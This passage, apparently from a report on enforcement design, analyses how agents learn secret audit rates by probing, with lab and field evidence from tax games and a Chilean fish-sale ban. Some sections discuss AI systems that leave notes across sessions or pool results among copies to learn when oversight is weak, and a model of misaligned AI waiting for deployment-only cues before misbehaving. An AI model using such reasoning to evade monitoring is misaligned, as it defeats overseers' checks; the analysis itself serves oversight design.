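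| Two rates, secret and redrawn for every report | All | None |

Changing the audit rate and announcing the change helps a regulator that has too few audits but hurts one that has enough. A secret rate that is redrawn for every report has neither effect, but a secret rate that changes slowly gives the agent a reason to test it, as in the earlier example of strict and lax months.

The manager may not need to probe, because inspectors' holidays, a budget announcement or a talkative official could hint at which regime is in force. Suppose strict months with a 20% audit rate and lax months with no audits are equally likely, and the manager gets a hint that is right 60% of the time. When the hint points to a lax month, there is a 40% chance that the month is strict, so the estimated audit rate is 8% and a false report is worth 0.2. The manager therefore falsifies reports whenever the hint points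 to a lax month, which happens in half of all months.

To prevent this, the regulator has to raise the strict rate until even a manager with a reassuring hint expects an audit rate of 10%. If the hint is right with probability h, the average rate has to be at least 5%/(1 − h). That is 12.5% if the hint is right 60% of the time, 20% if it is right 75% of the time, and 50% if it is right 90% of the time. If the rate is steady and the draws are independent, 10% is enough no matter how good the manager's sources are, unless they reveal the draw itself.

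## How fast a pattern can be learned, and what it costs to slow that down

An agent that keeps testing a constant but secret audit rate will eventually learn it. Secrecy therefore protects the overseer only until then, and simple statistics give a rough estimate of how long that takes.

### Counting the probes

Suppose the plant's manager will falsify reports freely only after strong evidence that the audit rate is below the 10% threshold. The simplest evidence is a run of unpunished probes. If the rate is 10%, the probability that n probes in a row go unpunished is 0.9^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. After 29 unpunished probes in a row, the manager can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

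The manager may never get such a run. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of 29 escapes in a row is 0.95^29, or about 23%. Even at a rate of 2%, it is only 56%.

If the regulator fines the manager for each detection but lets them carry on, the manager can learn from detections as well as escapes. Suppose the manager thinks the rate is either 5% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. Each escape multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and each detection halves them. If the rate really is 5%, a typical 20 probes bring 19 escapes and one detection, and multiply the odds by only 1.4. The odds take about 180 probes to reach 20 to 1.

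This method is called a likelihood-ratio test. The average evidence from one probe is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how easily data can distinguish a true distribution from a rival one. For a true rate p and a rival rate q, it is

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For 5% against 10%, the divergence is 0.0167. Dividing ln 20, which is about 3, by 0.0167 gives the 180 probes. When the two rates are close, the divergence is roughly (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of probes.

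| True audit rate | Probes for 20-to-1 odds against a 10% rate | Chance of no detection in that many probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 100% |
| 2% | 59 | 30% |
| 5% | 180 | 0.01% |
| 8% | 1,265 | Practically zero |
| 9% | 5,230 | Practically zero |

If the regulator removes the manager at the first detection, the manager has only a 0.01% chance of lasting 180 probes at a rate of 5%. An unbroken run of escapes is stronger evidence than a mixed record, so the manager could use fewer probes, and 56 straight escapes are enough for odds of 20 to 1. But the manager has less than a 6% chance of escaping 56 times in a row.

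These counts apply to a cautious agent, and a manager who goes by average profit doesn't need such high confidence. With the Beta(1, 9) beliefs used earlier, getting away with one false report makes the next one worthwhile, and the option value of probing can justify the first.

### Fines, memory and shared results

Learning the rate is cheap when the penalty is a fine. If the true rate is 5%, the 180 probes bring about nine fines, but the manager still makes about $90,000. Learning costs the manager money only if the rate is above the threshold. If the true rate is 20%, telling it apart from 5% takes about 21 probes, which lose an average of $1,000 each.

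An agent also has to remember its results. Suppose an AI system works in sessions of ten reports and starts each session with no record of earlier ones. At a 10% audit rate, ten straight escapes happen 35% of the time, so one session can't provide much evidence, and the system can't combine results across sessions. If it can leave notes for itself, it can complete a run of 29 escapes during its third session.

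Copies of an agent can also pool their results. If N copies face the same audit rate and each probes as often as a single agent would, they learn about N times faster. They need the same total number of probes, but removing the copies that are caught no longer prevents learning. With 180 copies making one probe each at a rate of 5%, the overseer removes about nine, and the other 171 or so have the answer. A later section describes AI agents that shared what they found.

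An overseer can draw a separate secret rate for each copy to limit what the copies learn by pooling their results. They then learn only the average rate, but this doesn't help the overseer if that average is below the threshold.

### Agents that cannot remember their tests

An overseer that controls an AI system's memory can do more to slow its learning. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer that wants to deploy an AI system but doesn't know whether the system shares its aims. The developer can't punish the system. It can only run tests that look exactly like the real task, erase the system's memory after each test, and refuse to deploy the system.

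The system knows the rules but can't tell whether it is in a test or in deployment, or how many tests it has already taken. A misaligned system gains R if it takes the bad action in deployment and loses 1 if it takes the good one. If the developer deploys only after N good results out of N, a system that always behaves badly never gets deployed, and one that always behaves well gets deployed but ends up with a loss. Its best plan is to choose at random each time, taking the good action with probability

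N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1, this probability is 25% for one test and 45% for ten. The chance that a misaligned system passes every test falls from 25% with one test to 1.3% with five and 0.04% with ten. A system could pass by behaving well every time, but because it can't tell tests from deployment, it would have to behave well in deployment too.

Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly even if a system gets hints about whether it is being tested or deployed, as long as every hint it might see in deployment also keeps appearing in tests. If some hint appeared only in deployment, the system could wait for it before misbehaving.

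If the system remembers its tests, the developer can randomise how many it runs. If every number up to 100 is equally likely, a misaligned system does best to misbehave at the first opportunity, and the developer catches it about 99% of the time. But this plan sometimes requires the developer to deploy a system it hasn't tested. Unless the developer can commit to doing that, a misaligned system can behave well until it knows that no tests are left. Chen and colleagues prove that the developer then does no better by testing than by relying on its initial opinion of the system. If the system's memory is erased, the tests still work without this commitment.

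### Changing the rate before the agent learns it

An overseer can also change its audit rate before an agent has time to learn it. Suppose the regulator switches between a lax rate and a strict rate that average 10%. If the rates are 0 and 20%, the manager needs about 14 probes to recognise a lax period with odds of 20 to 1. With rates of 5% and 15% the manager needs about 59 probes, and with 8% and 12% about 350. A manager who files 80 reports a month could therefore identify a lax month within a week if the rates were 0 and 20%. If they were 8% and 12%, the regulator could keep the same rate for four months before the manager reached those odds, even if every report were a probe.

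If the regulator changes the audit rate before the manager has had time to learn it, the manager can't track the rate with confidence. The manager still learns a little from each probe, unless the regulator redraws the rate for every report.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how well any learner can do when payoffs change. They measure a learner's regret as the gap between its average earnings and those of an oracle that always knows which option is currently best. Let T be the number of rounds, K the number of options and V the total amount by which average payoffs change, adding up the largest change in each round. In the worst case, every learner's regret is at least of the order of

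(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With payoffs that never change, the best learners have regret of only about √T.

The proof divides the game into batches. In each batch, one option chosen at random is slightly better than the rest, and the batch ends before any learner could reliably identify it. The next batch starts with a new draw, so nothing the learner found out carries over.

An algorithm that regularly discards everything it has learned comes close to this limit. Old observations make an estimate more precise but may be out of date, so the learner has to balance remembering against forgetting. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that a learner can also achieve the best possible order of regret by using only recent results or by giving older results less weight.

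The cube root limits how much an overseer gains by changing the audit rate more. If the rate changes eight times as much over the same period, the learner's worst-case regret only doubles. If the total change stays fixed as the game goes on, the regret per round shrinks towards zero. The overseer can keep every learner doing worse than the oracle permanently only if the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

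Even then, the bound shows only that some sequence with that much change defeats every learner. Others are easy to learn, such as a regular alternation of lax and strict months. Regret also doesn't measure the overseer's safety, since a manager facing an average audit rate of 5% can profit by falsifying everything.

Changing audit rates force a compliant agent to keep probing if it wants to know when enforcement has weakened. Zhang (2026) proves in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that even if a single try reveals an option's exact value, a learner must return to options it has rejected, because they may have improved since. Under silent audits, returning to a rejected option means committing a violation, and each violation gives the overseer a chance to catch the agent.

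### What unpredictability costs

Random audits find fewer problems than targeted ones. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reports contain honest mistakes, which no audit rate will deter, and 32 of those 40 are among the 200 reports with the highest risk scores. With 100 audits, the regulator finds 16 of the 40 on average if it audits only high-risk reports, and 4 if it picks from all 1,000 at random.

Pure targeting leaves 800 reports unaudited, and a manager who works out what raises the score can safely falsify those reports. The regulator needs 180 audits to cover half of the high-risk reports and 10% of the rest. Keeping the threshold rate everywhere therefore means either doing 80 more audits or missing 12 more mistakes.

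Switching between regimes also costs money. Suppose one month in five is strict and resuming audits after a lax month costs as much as ten audits, as in the earlier example of start-up costs. If regimes persist with λ = 0.9, the regulator restarts about once every five years. If it redraws the regime every month, it restarts almost twice a year, at a cost of about 19 audits a year. Frequent redrawing therefore makes probes less informative but is more expensive, while a steady rate avoids the restart cost altogether.

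Overseers that move around face a more complicated trade-off. In *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) studied drones that earn rewards for surveying an area while an unknown enemy watches them. The plan with the highest reward always takes the same action in the same situation, so an enemy who knows the plan can predict every move. The researchers therefore looked for the most random policy, measured by entropy, that keeps at least a chosen share of the highest reward.

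The simplest method mixes the best plan with a completely random one. If the best plan earns 100 and the random one earns 40, a drone that must earn 85 can give the random plan a quarter of the weight. More refined methods get more entropy for the same loss of reward. In ten simulated missions, three of the four methods reached the highest possible entropy, but only by giving up about half of the best reward.

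They also counted the yes-or-no questions that an enemy who knows the policy would need to ask to discover the drone's moves. With four equally likely directions, the entropy is 2 bits, and asking about one direction at a time takes 2.25 questions on average. Over a whole mission with an entropy of 8, the enemy needed about nine questions. This count measures how hard it is to discover moves chosen at random under a known policy, not how long it takes to learn an unknown rate.

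Teams found it harder to be unpredictable. Two drones that couldn't communicate failed to reach the highest entropy even at half the best reward, because their random choices sometimes made them work against each other. Similarly, inspectors who choose sites independently could turn up at the same plant.

Entropy is a less useful guide when the overseer knows what the enemy wants. In the earlier example of routine and major reports, splitting the audits evenly gave the highest entropy but left the major reports too exposed.

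### Patrols and travel time

The main drawback of randomizing a patrol is extra travel. *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance* (Duan, George and Bullo, 2018) designs routes that make it as hard as possible to predict when a patroller will return to a given place. For a fixed average return time, returns are hardest to predict when the chance of a return is the same at every step, which is the discrete version of a constant hazard.

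*Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (2020) explains that if a patroller could travel between any two places in one step, it should draw each destination independently, with fixed probabilities, regardless of its current position. This is the same method as the ten-sided die, but real distances make such a route slow.

Duan and colleagues tested their method on a map of 12 places in San Francisco, where the patroller had to visit each place in proportion to its recorded crimes. On their most unpredictable route, return times were about as hard to guess as a choice among 150 equally likely times, compared with 12 on the fastest random route. But their measure of average travel time between places rose from 24 minutes to 64.

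What the overseer randomises also matters. On a ring of eight places, Duan and colleagues compared their route with one that made the whole sequence of moves as unpredictable as possible. The second route took nearly twice as long to get around and had slightly more predictable return times. Much of its extra randomness didn't help against an intruder waiting at one site, who cares only about when the patroller will return there.

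Whether the extra travel is worthwhile depends on the penalty for getting caught. *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) models an attacker who chooses when and where to strike and how long to stay, and who gains more the longer the attack lasts. If getting caught only ends the attack, the defender should focus on returning to each site quickly. If it also brings a heavy penalty, even a small chance of capture deters the attacker, and unpredictable routes work better.

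### A secret rate or a few more audits

We can use the probe counts to compare the cost of secrecy with the cost of full deterrence. Suppose each audit costs the regulator $500 and the plant files 1,000 reports a year. The regulator keeps its audit rate steady and secret, and fines the plant when it detects a false report. The manager initially considers the true rate and 10% equally likely, makes 50 probes a year until the odds reach 20 to 1, and then falsifies every report.

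| Audit rate | Audit cost per report | Probes needed | Time for one plant | Time for ten plants that pool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | 59 | 1.2 years | 6 weeks |
| 5% | $25 | 180 | 3.6 years | 4 months |
| 8% | $40 | 1,265 | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | $50 | No number is enough | Never | Never |

Raising the rate from 5% to 8% costs another $15 per report and makes the secret last seven times as long. This might be worthwhile against a single cautious plant that won't operate for 25 years. Against ten plants that share their results, it adds about two years. The last $10 per report raises the rate to the threshold, where the plants have nothing profitable left to discover.

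At a 5% audit rate, the regulator saves $25,000 a year compared with the threshold rate. But once the manager has learned the rate, the regulator misses about 950 false reports a year, so the saving is worthwhile only if each missed report does less than about $26 of harm.

The table assumes that the manager holds back until almost certain of the pattern, which makes secrecy look more effective. A bolder manager would falsify far more reports from the start.

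### Budgets too small to deter anyone

Audit spending can also have a critical level below which it deters almost no one, as Das and colleagues find in their model of benefit claims. Suppose benefits pay $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, and being caught falsely claiming $3,000 costs the applicant $4,500. Someone entitled to $2,000 gains by claiming $3,000 unless at least 22% (1,000/4,500) of the $3,000 claims are audited.

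With 1,000 applicants, an agency that can do at most 222 audits can't rule out an outcome in which everyone claims the highest payment. When so many claims are false, each one is too unlikely to be audited for the penalty to deter it. Das and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the outcome that is worst for the agency. In that case, the agency does best by auditing only the highest claims and collecting the penalties. If the penalty were $7,500, the threshold would fall from 222 audits to 133.

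When the agency pays for each audit and has no fixed budget, doubling the penalty lets it halve its audit rates without changing any applicant's incentives. Cheaper audits never make the agency worse off, but the best policy may still tolerate some false claims. In one set of simulations, when most applicants were entitled to the highest payment, the agency did best by letting everyone claim it and saving the cost of enforcing honesty.

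Das and colleagues also asked whether an agency gains by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the week's claims. They found that a fixed set of rates does essentially as well when each audit costs money and penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments, so their model doesn't support changing rates for the sake of change. An agency that doesn't know how many people are entitled to each payment can still find good rates by trying different ones each round. It can do this openly, because applicants in the model see the rates before they claim and have nothing to learn by probing.

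Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find another critical level when firms can change how they break a rule. In their model, a firm that the regulator has caught can pay to redesign its conduct into a modified violation, which the regulator has to detect again. The firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning indefinitely, depending on how good detection is.

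Suppose, as a simplification, that a violation earns the firm 1 a month until the regulator detects it, each detection brings a fine of 1, and a redesign costs 3. Redesigning pays if the new violation lasts more than four months on average. If better monitoring cuts the average detection time from twelve months to six, the regulator handles twice as many cases a year, but the firm still does harm all the time. If the average is three months, the firm stops after its first detection, and if it is below one month, the firm never starts.

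The firm can use AI as well. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign from 3 to 1, the regulator has to detect violations within two months instead of four to make the firm stop. A regulator that had just crossed the old critical level would again catch one redesigned violation after another.

Human reviewers may become the bottleneck before detection does. Suppose 20 of the plant's 1,000 reports are false, and an AI monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. That makes 67 flags, 18 of them correct. If the staff can review only 40 and can't tell which are more likely to be correct, they catch about 11 false reports. Raising the monitor's detection rate to 99% would add less than one to that. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave only 28 flags, so the staff could review them all and catch all 18 false reports. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is short,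 the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

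## Laboratory experiments on how people learn audit risk

Most of the models assume that agents update their beliefs correctly or follow a learning rule with known guarantees. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do either. The experimenter sets the audit rate, decides what participants know about it, and sees every violation, including those that no audit catches.

Most of the evidence comes from tax games. In each round, participants receive an income, choose how much tax to pay, and risk an audit and a fine. Their real earnings depend on how they do in the game.

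### The bomb-crater effect

Guala and Mittone, in *Experiments in Economics*, and Mittone, in *Dynamic Behaviours in Tax Evasion*, had people file taxes repeatedly over a simulated "taxpaying life". Their most robust finding was that people paid much less right after an audit. They called this the *bomb-crater effect*, after First World War soldiers who are said to have hidden in fresh craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to land in the same place. Garrido and Mittone (2008), in *A Description of Experimental Tax Evasion Behavior Using Finite Automata*, found the same effect in data from Chile and Italy.

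Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009), in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, studied 120 business students in Trento, Italy. The students played 60 rounds and owed 200 units of tax in each. They knew that the audit rate was 15% and that detection meant paying the missing tax plus a fine of three times that amount. The deterrence threshold was therefore an audit rate of 25%, so a student who cared only about average earnings would have evaded all the tax. The 30 students in the control group, whose audits fell in random rounds, still paid 113 units a round on average.

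In that group, students who had paid in full were audited 110 times. In 58 of those cases (53%), the student paid less in the next round, and in 34 of the 58 the student paid nothing. The researchers had fixed the number of audits at nine, so an audit in the first round lowered the chance of one in later rounds, from 15% to 13.6%. But the students didn't know about the quota, and such a small change could hardly justify so large a response.

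People may pay less tax after an audit because they misread chance and think another audit is unlikely so soon. They may also evade to win back the money they lost in fines. Kastlunger and colleagues favour the first explanation, because honest students had no fines to recover and yet cut their payments more often than evaders did (53% against 37%). However, evaders who were already paying nothing couldn't pay less, which weakens this comparison.

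The evidence for loss recovery has a similar flaw. Among 59 cases in which an evader paid less after an audit, larger fines were correlated with lower payments in the next round, at −0.47. But the students with the largest fines had paid the least to begin with, and the calculation included only those who then paid even less, so some correlation was bound to appear.

Kasper and Rablen tested the first explanation directly by paying people to estimate their own audit risk. They reminded 85 participants in every round that the rate was 10%, but their estimates still fell after an audit. Another 89 participants knew only that the rate was constant and equally likely to be anything from 5% to 15%. By Bayes' rule, a first audit should have raised their estimate from 10% to about 10.8%. Their estimates fell instead, though by less than in the first group.

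People may evade more after an audit even if they have correct beliefs about the overall audit rate. Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2016), in *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, ran 30 rounds with 144 students in sessions of 24. The computer audited six people per round, a rate of 25%. Students knew that the number was constant but not what it was, and they could see how many of five other students had been audited. Even the quarter whose guesses about the number stayed closest to the evidence evaded more after their own audits. Audits of the others had no significant effect on how much they evaded.

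Mittone and colleagues suggest that people use slow reasoning to estimate the risk and faster, more emotional thinking to decide what to pay. A simpler explanation may be that the students guessed how many people the authority had audited in total, not whether it would audit them next. Someone can know that six people in 24 get audited each round and still believe that they won't be next because they have already had their turn.

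### Does compliance really fall?

The drop in payments may be partly an artefact. In *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?*, Kasper and Alm compared audited participants with unaudited ones over the same rounds. Payments went up and down a lot in both groups, with little difference between them. Without such a comparison, researchers can mistake ordinary fluctuation for a response to audits.

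Kasper and Rablen also point out that a person who has paid in full can only pay the same or less next time, which biases payments after an audit downwards. Correcting for such limits turned the estimated effect of an audit from negative to positive in the group with the known 10% rate. The correction leaves out observations near the limits, which may be much of the data, since about 65% of reports in tax games declare either everything or nothing.

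The evidence that people think another audit is less likely after they have had one is therefore stronger than the evidence that they then pay less tax. This belief is mistaken and gives them no advantage when audits are drawn independently, but it would be correct under a quota or a fixed timetable.

### When the audits stop

Kastlunger and colleagues gave their other students the same nine audits in different patterns. One group had all of them in the first 20 rounds, beginning with three in a row. Another had them between rounds 20 and 39. The table gives the average payment per round, out of the 200 due.

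| Rounds | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits in rounds 1–20 | 123 | 144 | 141 | 104 | 82 | 71 |
| Audits in rounds 20–39 | 121 | 117 | 129 | 125 | 125 | 104 |

In the first group, compliance continued for about ten rounds after the audits stopped and then fell by half. The students would have become more careful as the gap grew if they had thought that an audit was "due".

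The students responded reasonably when they stopped believing the announced rate. If every round had a 15% chance of an audit, a student would go 40 rounds without one only 0.15% of the time. Suppose a student thought at the start of the quiet period that there was a 1% chance the audits had stopped. By Bayes' rule, that probability would have risen to 21% after 20 quiet rounds and 87% after 40.

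Moving a single audit later can be enough to remind people of the risk. In a second study with 60 students, Kastlunger and colleagues moved one of the nine early audits to round 31, and payments then held up until about round 50.

A fourth group in the first study faced audits in every second round up to round 18, and none after that. Its members paid 17% less in taxes and fines over the game than the other groups, apparently because they worked out the pattern.

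### Underweighting rare losses

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who knew the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two options. Half read a description of the outcomes and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, for free, to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

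One of the problems closely resembles a decision whether to comply. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. If the certain loss represents obeying a rule and the larger one represents getting caught breaking it, the deterrence threshold is 3/32, or 9.4%. At 10%, the gamble was slightly worse on average than the certain loss. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled the outcomes.

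The students who sampled behaved as if rare events were less likely than they really were, which psychologists call *underweighting*. Much of this happened because they stopped sampling early. The median student drew about 15 samples per problem, or roughly seven per button. Someone who tries a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across the six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied.

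Researchers disagree about how much of the effect goes beyond such bad luck in sampling. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that sampling error explained the gap, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even after allowing for it. Either way, if an overseer keeps the audit rate secret, many agents will conclude from a few escapes that violations are safe.

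Later experiments suggest that escaping a penalty still affects people's choices when they know the odds, as they would if an overseer published its audit rate. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first. After fewer than five rounds of feedback, most prefer the gamble, even though the stated odds have not changed.

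This is a serious problem for rare random audits. Getting away with a violation may encourage real people to try again, even under a published lottery, where escaping an audit gives them no new information about the odds. Kasper and Alm also conclude from another tax experiment that audits that fail to catch violations may make some taxpayers less compliant.

The remedy may be to have people decide before they start gathering experience. In an experiment in her thesis, Saredi let participants commit in advance to paying their taxes. Most did, and most then complied.

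### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

Becker's argument for rare audits with heavy fines assumes that people respond to the expected penalty. Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, tested this in four studies with 816 students and online participants, who repeatedly faced temptations to break a rule. One policy paired frequent inspections with small fines, the other paired rare inspections with large fines, and the expected penalty was the same under both.

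The frequent inspections prevented more violations than the rarer ones, even when researchers announced the size of the large fine beforehand. The advantage was greatest among people who had broken the rule most often without enforcement. It was also larger when the rarer inspections were very rare, and it disappeared when both policies inspected at moderate rates.

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* tests an explanation called reliance on small samples, which holds that people behave as if they remember only a few past outcomes. If so, enforcement works when obeying the rule gives better results than breaking it in most small samples.

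The plant's regulator can deter a calculating manager equally well by auditing 10% of reports with a loss of $9,000 or 1% with a loss of $99,000. But suppose the manager considers only what happened after the last seven false reports. The chance that at least one of them was caught is 52% at the 10% audit rate and 7% at the 1% rate, regardless of the size of the fine. The audit rate has to be at least 9.4% for that chance to reach 50%. A higher penalty therefore can't fully replace more audits when people learn this way.

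Learning from small samples could also explain why offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. Becker suggested instead that they do so because they enjoy risk. One experiment tested his suggestion and found that risk-seeking participants were not deterred more by the certainty of punishment than by its severity when the offence broke even or paid on average.

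Frequent audits can also be random, so the laboratory evidence doesn't show that audits have to be predictable or that randomness is the problem. Even when expected penalties are equal, frequent audits cost more to run because they require more inspections. An overseer has to weigh that extra cost against the violations that rare audits fail to prevent.

### Hiding the audit rate

A secret audit rate gives a rational agent a reason to probe, but some people may avoid a risk because they don't know its size. In a laboratory game about speeding, uncertainty about the enforcement regime significantly reduced violations. In another, the experimenters varied whether drivers could see how likely monitoring was on each of two roads, and people treated unknown odds differently from known ones.

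The tax games also suggest that people may overestimate a hidden audit rate. In Mittone and colleagues' experiment, the students guessed 31.5% on average when the true rate was 25%. They evaded only about 42% of the tax they owed, although the fine equaled the evaded tax, which put the deterrence threshold at an audit rate of 50%. But the rate was hidden from every student, so the experiment can't show whether they would have evaded more if they had known it.

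These findings don't contradict the theory, because participants heard about every audit and so had little reason to probe. The games were also short. Kasper and Rablen's participants played 30 rounds, about half the number needed to tell a 5% rate from a 15% rate with confidence. A secret rate could deter people at first but encourage them to test it over a longer period, particularly under silent audits.

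People may also respond weakly to a changing inspection rate even when they understand it. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether earlier inspections had found them compliant. Compliance changed less sharply than theory predicted. A simple model of bounded rationality, in which people make mistakes when choosing the best action, fitted their behaviour better.

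### Small stakes and practised subjects

The students in Trento earned about €10 for an hour's work, and the largest loss in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment was 64 cents. Nobody could lose a job or a licence, so a participant who got caught could carry on. Kasper and Rablen paid participants for the tax decision in only one randomly chosen round, so evading in a later round couldn't make up for a fine in an earlier one. Their game is therefore a poor test of whether people try to recover real losses.

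Many participants are also experienced in laboratory experiments. Guerra and Harrington (2024) studied 3,000 people at 16 laboratories in six countries and found that behaviour in a tax experiment was related to earlier experience of experiments, but only among people who had already taken part in at least two. Unlike first-time taxpayers, experienced participants may have learned how such games usually work.

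The experiments are better evidence about individuals who make quick, repeated decisions than about organisations or machines that analyse an audit policy. A company can hire a statistician and keep records for years, and a computer program can store every outcome, so neither has to rely on its last seven attempts.

Field studies usually find that compliance rises after an audit, and Kasper and Rablen produced a rise in the laboratory by changing how they selected people to audit. They told a third group, of 99 participants, that each round they would audit the 10% who reported the least income. After an audit, those participants raised their estimates of how much the others were reporting, and reported more income themselves.

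## Field trials and inspection records

Inspectors' own records are weak evidence of whether inspection works. They contain only the violations that inspectors found, so a falling count may mean that people are committing fewer violations or hiding more of them. The most useful field studies measure conduct separately, for example by sending undercover shoppers to buy illegal goods or by tracking pollution from satellites.

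### What inspections taught fish vendors

Chile bans catching or selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a 2015 trial, run with the national fisheries service, that tested several ways of enforcing the ban.

Vendors sell most hake in open-air markets. The same group of vendors, called a circuit, moves between several markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the trial's 106 circuits to inspections. In 39 of those circuits, inspectors were meant to come on the same days every week. In the other 44, the researchers drew the days at random. They also varied the frequency, with one visit a week in 49 circuits and two in the other 34. At each visit, two officials checked every fish stall. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. In some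 areas, the fisheries service also used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers not to buy hake that month.

In the researchers' model, each inspection has two opposite effects. Like the plant's manager facing a secret audit rate, vendors start with beta-distributed beliefs about the chance of a visit, and each visit raises their estimate. But each visit also teaches them how inspectors work. If inspectors rarely open the cooler at the back of a stall, a vendor learns to keep the hake there. As a vendor gains experience, a visit therefore becomes less likely to lead to a fine.

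Suppose selling hake for a day is worth 1 to a vendor, the fine is 18, and hiding the fish costs 0.1, which are typical values in the researchers' simulations. An inexperienced vendor, who can only sell openly, stops if the chance of a visit seems higher than 1/18, or 5.6%. A vendor who has learned the inspectors' habits and can escape 70% of fines keeps selling until the chance reaches 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7%, which is three times as high.

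Vendors in this model have no reason to probe, because they see every visit and the researchers assume that they learn as much from it whether or not they are selling hake. The trial therefore shows how agents learn from audits they can see. It is weaker evidence about silent audits, where an agent learns something only by committing a violation.

To find out what inspectors missed, the researchers trained 29 people, mostly women in their forties, to pose as ordinary shoppers. The trainees visited stalls about 900 times during the ban and asked for hake even when none was on display. They didn't know which markets were due for inspections.

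The table shows how each policy changed the share of stalls where shoppers could buy hake in any form, compared with the control group. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Policy | Change in percentage points | Standard error | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable visits | −6.0 | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable visits | −19.2 | 9.4 | $4.51 |
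| Frequent visits | −7.0 | 9.5 | $17.79 |
| Infrequent visits | −16.2 | 9.0 | $4.13 |
| Consumer campaign only | −13.1 | 7.4 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable visits reduced sales significantly more than predictable ones (p = 0.036). They cost 10% more to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but the researchers estimated that these visits saved about three times as many fish.

Predictable visits seem to have failed because vendors sold their hake in other markets and on other days. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited, and less likely to hide it there. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

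Inspectors didn't carry out all the planned visits, and nearly a third of the circuits assigned to inspection got none. Circuits on the unpredictable schedule received an average of 2.7 visits on 1.7 different weekdays, compared with 2.4 visits on 1.3 weekdays for the others. Some of the unpredictable schedule's benefit may therefore have come from reaching more markets, which would have helped even if vendors had known the dates.

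### Why frequent visits may have backfired

Vendors found two ways to avoid fines. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it had been caught in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that their "frozen" fish was fresh.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak included hidden and frozen fish, the reduction shrank to 13.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. Shoppers found no vendors hiding or freezing hake in circuits that had only the consumer campaign, or in control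 markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected circuit. In control markets closer to an inspected circuit, about 4% of vendors did so, probably because news of the inspections had spread.

According to the fisheries service's own records, inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of stalls, about a third of the rate that the shoppers found.

Frequent visits gave vendors more chances to learn these tricks. Circuits assigned to frequent visits received 4.1 on average, compared with 1.4 for the rest. Sales were similar in the two groups early in the month, but by the end vendors with frequent visits were selling more. The researchers conclude that an overseer may do better to hold back some inspections even when they are cheap. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) describe a similar result from a 2016 model by Deniz Okat. In that model, the agent learns about the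 auditor's methods from each audit, so fewer audits can deter fraud better even if audits cost nothing.

The field evidence for this conclusion is weak. The 9-point gap between frequent and infrequent visits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and the researchers hadn't specified their tests of the learning model in advance. In their simulations, frequent visits work better at first, do worse for a while as vendors learn to evade fines, and work better again in the long run. The trial lasted only a month, so it may have coincided with the phase when frequent visits do worse. The backfiring also depended on a loophole, which was that inspectors didn't fine vendors for frozen hake. If they had, vendors would probably have learned much less from extra visits.

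### Drivers who could take another road

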